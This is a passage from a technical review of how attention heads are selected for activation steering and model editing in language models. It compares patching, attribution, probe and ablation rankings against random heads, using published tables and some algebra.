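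The first stage needs two conditions to produce a good shortlist. The true attribution scores on either side of the cut-off must differ by at least the margin that the section on stability gives for the sample size. Direct attribution must also predict the effects of intervention well. Li, Khargonekar and Shen prove that if indirect effects and nonlinearities contribute at most $\varepsilon$, the effects of ablating or patching a set lie within $\varepsilon$ of its summed attributions. Without that condition, BUC could recover the attribution shortlist perfectly and still discard an important early head. Across 500 sampled sets for each letter order, summed attribution correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablation. These correlations are encouraging but don't bound the error for any particular head.

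The greedy stage has its own guarantee, for a simpler score without the penalty for overshooting. Adding heads must never lower this score. Also, whatever heads are already in the set, the separate gains from adding others must sum to at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the gain from adding them all together. Greedy selection then achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible score, or 63% if $\gamma = 1$. For the backup heads A and B, the separate gains are zero and the joint gain is 3, so $\gamma = 0$ and the guaranteed fraction is also 0.

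In 17% to 31% of the cases tested, adding a head lowered the score that BUC uses. Greedy selection still came within 0.043 of the best score in pools of eight heads, which are small enough to search exhaustively.

The next table compares BUC with two rankings of individual heads, using equal numbers of heads. Each figure is the sum of removal and recovery, with a maximum of 2.

| Order of the letters | Direct logit attribution | Single-head patching | BUC |
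|---|---|---|---|
| All B's first | 1.880 | 1.865 | 1.880 |
| All C's first | 1.352 | 1.285 | 1.414 |
| Alternating | 1.765 | 1.695 | 1.830 |
| Random | 1.611 | 1.520 | 1.689 |

BUC's gain over direct attribution is at most 5%, and it comes entirely from recovery. On removal alone, BUC did slightly worse for all four orders. It was also the only method that selected heads by the measure used in the comparison. Li, Khargonekar and Shen note that nobody has tested the greedy stage against taking the heads with the best individual BUC scores from the same pool. The gain may therefore come entirely from better scoring of individual heads rather than from the joint search.

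### Overfitting the selection data

A search over sets has more ways to fit chance patterns in the data than a ranking does. With 1,024 heads, a ranking uses 1,024 estimated effects, while a joint search can also fit about 524,000 pairwise interactions. Yan and colleagues selected heads on 44 WinoGender examples and 160 WinoBias examples, and reported no results for the selected sets on held-out examples. A set's advantage of a few percent over the K top-ranked heads could shrink or disappear on new sentences.

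Li, Khargonekar and Shen used separate batches for selection and evaluation, but the evaluation prompts were new only when the letter order was random. In a separate run with random letter order and eight heads per method, BUC's combined score was 0.039 higher than that of direct attribution (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.065). BUC's advantage can therefore hold on new prompts of the same kind, though it is small.

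None of these experiments added a steering vector to the selected heads. A joint search for steering would have to apply the steering edit to each candidate set and compare the best set with the top K heads on new prompts. The extra computation is easiest to justify when steering the top K together has a much smaller effect than their individual effects predict, which one joint run can reveal. That run would miss backup heads that all score near zero individually.

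## Which criteria predict where steering works

A ranking or joint search is useful for steering only if the edit works better at the heads it selects than at other heads. Researchers can test this by steering heads chosen by different criteria, but factors other than the choice of heads can easily affect the result.

### Conditions of a fair test

A fair comparison of criteria uses the same kind of steering vector, calculated from the same examples, for every set of heads. Otherwise, a criterion can look good because it was tested with a better vector. *LocUS*, for instance, used different vectors from ITI as well as different heads. Every set should also contain the same number of heads, since steering 48 heads usually has more effect than steering eight.

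Researchers should tune the steering strength separately for each criterion. If all criteria share one strength, the heads that seem best may simply be those where the edit adds the longest vector to the residual stream. Dutta and colleagues' comparison with random heads has this weakness. Researchers should also tune on examples that aren't in the final test, because picking the best of many strengths on the test examples exaggerates every method's success.

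The random heads in the comparison should come from the same layers as the chosen ones. If they steer just as well, the criterion identifies the right layers but not the right heads. One random set is too few, since random sets of the same size can give very different results, as Das found on Ultravox. The test should also measure how many answers each set breaks, because a set that changes the behaviour more but breaks more answers is not clearly better.

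### Generative Causal Mediation

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind while testing their method, Generative Causal Mediation, which ranks heads by their effect on the probability of whole responses. They compared five ways of choosing heads:

- activation patching
- attribution patching
- zero ablation, which they call attention head knockouts
- ITI's linear probes
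- random choice from the whole model

They combined each of these with three edits. The first adds a multiple of the difference-in-means vector. The second, mean steering, replaces the head's output with a multiple of its average output on the contrasting prompts. The third uses representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains a small adapter on prompts paired with the desired responses. They took a steering vector from the adapter's weights and scaled it like the others.

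The models were SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, all from 2023 or 2024. The three tasks were to make the model refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku that the user claims to love, and answer in verse. Each task had 50 pairs of prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered 12 fractions of the heads (each whole percentage from 1% to 10%, then 50% and 100%) at ten strengths, which gives 120 settings for each combination of model, task, edit and selection method, and 16,200 in total.

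Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it got top marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency, so incoherent verse counted as a failure. The table gives the average success rate over all strengths and fractions of heads. The overall averages are from the paper, and the averages for each edit are calculated from its results for each model and task.

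| Choice of heads | Difference in means | Mean steering | ReFT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Zero ablation | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Attribution patching did as well as exact patching, so errors in its gradient approximation made little difference to steering. Probes did better than random choice but worse than patching. Zero ablation did worst overall, though it beat the probes when steering used the difference in means. Mean steering overwrites a head's whole output, which may do the most harm at heads the model needs, and zero ablation selects those heads.

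The overall order has several exceptions. With mean steering, heads chosen by probes had a success rate of 0.45 at getting Qwen to write verse, compared with 0.20 for activation patching and 0.18 for attribution patching. With the same edit in SOLAR, probes also beat activation patching on verse (0.33 to 0.13) and criticism (0.61 to 0.46). With the difference in means, probes beat patching only on refusal in OLMo (0.58 to 0.55). ReFT almost never got SOLAR to write verse, whichever heads it used.

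Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the three causal methods significantly beat a baseline. Each edit had 18 comparisons, covering three models, three tasks and two baselines (probes and random heads). At least one causal method did so in 17 comparisons (94%) with the difference in means, 14 (78%) with mean steering and 8 (44%) with ReFT.

Compared with probes alone, patching has a clear advantage when the edit adds a difference in means, winning eight of nine significance tests. Its advantage is much less reliable with the other two edits, where it wins five and three of nine. Even these counts favour the causal methods, because a win by any one of the three is enough. The tests also treat the 120 settings as independent observations, although all of them use the same 50 prompts and many share heads.

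### What the averages conceal

Averaging results over a range of steering strengths favors heads that respond to weak edits. For example, when the edit was the difference in means at 10% of Qwen's heads, steering the heads chosen by activation patching produced refusals in 56% of cases at strength 2, compared with 8% for random heads. At strength 8, the rates were 76% and 94%. Heads that need less strength are useful if stronger edits do more damage, but steering does not necessarily work better at those heads.

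The next table takes the best of the ten strengths for each choice of heads, again with Qwen and the difference in means.

| Choice of heads | Refusal, 5% of heads | Refusal, 10% | Verse, 5% | Verse, 6% | Verse, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 90% | 88% | 46% | 48% | 82% |
| Attribution patching | 80% | 88% | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Zero ablation | 30% | 90% | 74% | 88% | 92% |
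| Linear probes | 56% | 34% | 36% | 42% | 44% |
| Random | 68% | 94% | 0% | 98% | 82% |

With separately chosen strengths, patching clearly beat random heads on refusal at 5% of heads but had no advantage at 10%. On verse, random heads never succeeded at 5% and almost always succeeded at 6%. This suggests that each fraction had its own random draw and that the draws varied widely, as in Das's experiment. Zero ablation had the lowest overall average, but it found better heads for verse than patching did at all three sizes.

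These figures are rough. Each comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is up to 7 percentage points, and choosing the best strength on those same prompts inflates all of them. They also cover only one model and one edit. But they show that the order of the averages does not reliably predict which heads steer best at a well-chosen strength.

Two of the 12 fractions, 100% and 50%, carry little information about the choice of heads. When every head is steered, all five methods edit the same heads and get the same result. At 50%, even two random selections share half their heads. Steering at either fraction also tends to fail at high strengths, because so many edits ruin the text. Including these two fractions pulls the five methods' averages closer together.

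The comparison put the probes at a disadvantage. Fifty pairs give 100 examples, and a four-to-one split leaves only 20 for validation, so chance largely determines how the heads rank. The probes also read each head's output at the last token of the response, while steering changed head outputs at the prompt tokens. Patching also acts on the prompt, so its scores measured something closer to the intervention. With more examples and probes on prompt tokens, probe accuracy might have been a better predictor of where steering works.

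The main results also use the same prompts to choose heads, calculate vectors and measure success. To check whether steering carried over, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the best causal selection for each model and task on other datasets: ordinary instructions for refusal, questions from people who state an opinion for sycophancy, and creative writing prompts for verse. Each test used three samples of 100 prompts.

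| Task | Success on new datasets |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 40–80% |
| Writing in verse | 20–80% |
| Reducing sycophancy | 10–30% |

The ranges cover the three models. Reducing sycophancy was the easiest task on the original prompts, where even a random 3% of Qwen's heads reached 100% at one strength. Perhaps the vector mostly encoded the difference between "I love this haiku" and "I hate this haiku", the only words that differed in each pair. The test on new datasets did not include heads chosen by probes or at random, so it does not show whether patching keeps its advantage there.

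Selecting heads may not be necessary. Adding the unscaled difference in means at every head of Qwen produced refusals in 94% of cases, criticism in 100% and verse in 94%. On the new datasets, steering every head sometimes worked as well as steering selected ones, depending on the model and task, but its effects on fluency and relevance were less predictable. Adding the unscaled difference at every head only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The selections that steered with the fewest heads tended to lower those scores the most.

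This contradicts the original ITI experiment, in which steering selected heads worked better than steering all of them. The two experiments differ in model, vector, task and where the edit is applied, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that selection may matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several properties at once, but they did not test this.

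### Larger effects and more damage

Yan and Yao's study of secure code generation compares heads ranked by ablation with heads ranked by probes, using the same safety vector for both. On average, the two selections tied on a joint score for safe and correct programs, but their separate rates for safety and correctness differed. All figures are percentages of programs written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

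| Flaw | Vulnerable: no edit | Vulnerable: probe heads | Vulnerable: causal heads | Correct: no edit | Correct: probe heads | Correct: causal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 9.8 |
| Certificate checks | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 55.2 | 60.8 |
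| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 54.9 |
| Average | 41.9 | 33.1 | 21.1 | 57.7 | 63.7 | 51.6 |

For all five flaws, steering the causal heads produced fewer vulnerable programs than steering the probe heads, but for four of them it also produced fewer correct programs. The causal ranking is therefore better if the only goal is to remove the flaws, but neither ranking has an overall advantage if the programs must also work. Steering the whole residual stream at the layer with the best probe did about as well, with an average joint score of 43.6% compared with 42.2% for each set of heads.

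The difference in vulnerability rates partly reflects how Yan and Yao tuned the edits. They report the strength and number of heads that gave the best joint score. For cross-site scripting, the strength was 1 at the probe heads and 2 at the causal heads. A stronger edit at the probe heads might have removed more flaws but reduced correctness. For path traversal, the edit covered 64 probe heads but only 32 causal ones. Yan and Yao did not steer random heads.

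Yan and Yao measure a head's causal effect by zero ablation, which predicted where steering works only inconsistently in the experiments of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. Zero ablation did beat probes in those experiments when steering used the difference in means, as Yan and Yao's did, so the two studies are consistent on this point. Yan and Yao suggest that patching in counterfactual outputs instead of zeros could improve their ranking.

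They reduced the damage by adding a second steering vector, the difference between safe programs that work and safe programs that do not, at heads chosen for their effect on correctness. The heads used for the two vectors overlapped by between 2 of 32 and 25 of 64, depending on the flaw. The average joint score rose from 42.2% to 57.9%. For unsafe deserialization, the share of vulnerable programs fell to zero and 94.1% of programs were correct. They did not test a correctness vector at heads chosen by probes, so the results do not favour either ranking. The results do suggest that a criterion for one behaviour can overlook the chosen heads' other effects.

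Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found the same trade-off with a different edit. They steer a head's query vector, which determines where the head looks:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \lambda r$$

Here $r$ is the difference between the mean queries on the two classes of example, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. The edit changes the attention score for token $j$ by $\lambda\, r \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $k_j$ is the token's key and $d$ is the head's dimension. Adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the softmax output, so the edit redirects attention only to the extent that $r \cdot k_j$ differs between tokens.

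On ordinary tasks, Luo and colleagues call the smallest set of tokens that gets 80% of a head's attention the focus set. They score each head by how easily the edit could pull attention away from it:

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a,b}\,\big(r \cdot (k_a - k_b)\big)^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

where $a$ runs over tokens in the focus set and $b$ over the rest. Only about 10% to 20% of heads had high scores. They compared these "risk heads" with discriminative heads, at which a classifier based on the difference in means is most accurate. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering the risk heads made the answers more truthful than steering equally many discriminative heads did. It also reduced accuracy more on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K.

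In a second experiment, they steered different parts of the model at the same strength. The TruthfulQA score combines truthful and informative answers.

| Heads steered | TruthfulQA score | Accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| The 20% with the highest risk | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| The other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| All, with a corrected vector at the 20% | 64.1 | 62.6 |

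Per head, the risk heads improved truthfulness about three times as much as the others, but they reduced performance on other tasks about seven times as much. Ranking heads only by the strength of steering would therefore put them first, even though they have the worst balance of gain and harm.

The last row shows that much of the harm comes from the vector rather than the heads. Luo and colleagues removed the part of $r$ that moves attention between the focus set and the other tokens. At the risk heads, the remaining part kept 88% of the gain in truthfulness and caused 21% of the loss. A ranking of heads by damage under one vector may therefore not hold for another.

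In one example of this harm, they steered the model toward seeking power and gave it 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. In 11 answers, it wrongly stated that information was missing. One problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15, but the model answered that the price was not provided. With the corrected vectors, the model wrongly reported missing information in one answer.

The heads were compared in only one model, and the GSM8K scores come from only 100 questions. Luo and colleagues do not report a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen heads. Because they edit queries, their results may not apply to edits of the head output $z$, which leave the head's own attention weights unchanged.

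### When edits succeed almost anywhere

The most cited evidence against using causal scores to choose a site comes from Hase and colleagues, who studied edits to stored facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activations. In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
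2. Add random noise to the encoding of "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Restore the original feed-forward outputs at one token, in a few adjacent layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

A large tracing effect at some layers indicates that those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues then edited 652 facts in GPT-J at different layers using ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had located the fact.

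Tracing effects did not reliably predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. It is therefore better to edit every fact at one layer that generally works well than to choose a layer for each fact from its tracing result.

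One limitation is that almost every edit worked. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. With so little variation, no score could have predicted much, and the 94.7% must largely reflect failures in the last layer. But the lack of variation cannot fully explain the results, because they were similar when Hase and colleagues used other measures of success, including whether the edit held for reworded prompts and left related facts unchanged.

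They also tried variants of the edit that were closer to causal tracing. In one, they noised the subject, as tracing does, and trained the edit to restore the right answer. Tracing predicted success better for this variant than for the others, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success than the choice of layer did. They conclude that finding where a model carries information, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a change works best.

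The study concerns feed-forward layers and weight edits, so it does not directly test any ranking of attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested head selection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated ITI on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and compared the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate to 16 random sets of 16 heads. They used the usual difference-in-means edit and tried a range of strengths for each set.

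Heads chosen by probe accuracy improved truthfulness much more than random sets of heads, many of which barely changed it (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference). Li and colleagues did not make this comparison in the original ITI experiments, and the result supports choosing heads by probe accuracy. The random heads came from the whole model, though, so the advantage may come partly from the choice of layers.

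Wang and Veitch then kept the same heads but replaced the fixed vector with an edit trained to make the true answer to each question more likely relative to a false one. With this edit, the probe heads did about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of every attention layer. The random heads often did just as well, so the probe heads' performance is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

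Editing a single head was sometimes enough to match the fine-tuned model. This worked for five of 24 randomly chosen heads, each tested separately, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Heads chosen for high probe accuracy kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, not what it writes.

The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the trained edits were not fully confined to the chosen heads. At head $h$ the edit was

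$$z^{l,h} \leftarrow z^{l,h} + (a \cdot z^{l})\, b_h$$

where $z^{l}$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer and $a$ and $b_h$ are learned. The edit added a vector through one head, but it could set the size of that vector by reading every head in the layer. An edit at an uninformative head could thus use information from its neighbours.

### How the kind of edit could explain the disagreement

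The two experiments of Wang and Veitch used the same model, task and heads, so the edit must account for the difference between them. Some algebra suggests why. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the residual stream. A small change $\delta$ to a head's output then changes the measure by about

$$g^\top W_O\, \delta$$

With a fixed vector, $\delta = \alpha v$, and $v$ is the difference in the head's own outputs between two classes of input. The edit works only if the head already carries a difference that pushes the output the right way. A trained edit can use any direction. If its length is at most $\rho$, the best it can do is

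$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho}\; g^\top W_O\, \delta = \rho\, \lVert W_O^\top g \rVert$$

Whether a trained edit at a head can steer the model depends only on whether the head's output matrix $W_O$ can write in a useful direction, not on what the head carries. Most heads can do this to some extent. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the head output has 128, the columns of $W_O$ are orthogonal and have length one, and the useful direction $g$ has no special relation to the head. The best edit then achieves about $\sqrt{128/4096} = 18\%$ of the effect of an ideal edit to the whole stream. A vector of the same length unrelated to the behaviour typically achieves $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1.6\%$, so training makes an edit at an arbitrary head about eleven times as effective.

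Noise in the steering vectors adds to the gap. Wang and Veitch point out that ITI calculates its vectors from the same activations it uses to rank the heads. At a head with low probe accuracy, the class means hardly differ, so the estimated vector is mostly noise and the edit is bound to fail. The ranking may therefore find heads where this particular vector works without identifying heads with a special role in truthfulness.

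If this explanation is right, the choice of heads should matter most when the edit can use only what a head already contains. The results of Zeng and colleagues fit, since their edit rescales existing signals and worked far better at heads chosen by direct logit attribution than at heads excluded by that method. The explanation also fits ROME's success at nearly every layer, because ROME optimises its edit to produce the new answer. In Yin and colleagues' comparison of trained offsets, random heads averaged only 4 points behind the best selection, although the gap was larger on some tasks.

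The drop from 94% to 44% in Generative Causal Mediation supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. ReFT steered less well than the plain difference in means for every choice of heads, so the vectors taken from its adapters were far from the best possible edits. Mean steering complicates the conclusion further because it needs no training, yet patching had hardly any advantage over probes when it was used. Training also does not make every behaviour steerable. In the arithmetic puzzles where class separation failed to pick useful heads, trained vectors did not reliably help either.

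Another possible explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues is that the tracing scores for individual facts are too noisy to predict anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts, and the layer with the largest effect was 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. Such noise would weaken the correlation with editing success even if the true location mattered. Head rankings are less affected by this noise because they average over many prompts.

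Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose that an edit can succeed in the wrong place because changing activations along some direction can switch on a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use for the task but which affects the output when activated. They show that this effect is linked to rank-one edits to facts, the kind ROME makes. On this account, tracing correctly finds the pathway the model normally uses, but the edit works through a different one.

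Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but argue that a better way of locating facts helps. They fine-tuned selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Fine-tuning the parts chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

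The researchers got better results from the feed-forward layers that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream, before later components turn it into an answer. For the sports facts, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the athlete's sport rises fastest. The selections they compared had the same number of parameters, and they included random feed-forward components as a control.

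Edits to the lookup layers held up better mainly in two harder tests. In one, Guo and colleagues asked the model about the edited facts in multiple-choice form. In the other, they retrained the edited model on half of the original facts to see whether the other half came back. They suggest that an edit guided by effects on the output tends to change how the model expresses a fact but leaves the fact itself in the residual stream, where other components can use it.

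So where an edit is made can matter even when the edit is trained, if success means more than changing the answer to the original prompt. Guo and colleagues edited the weights of feed-forward layers, and their result may or may not hold for steering attention heads. The closest test for heads is by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, whose experiments on new datasets covered only causally chosen heads.
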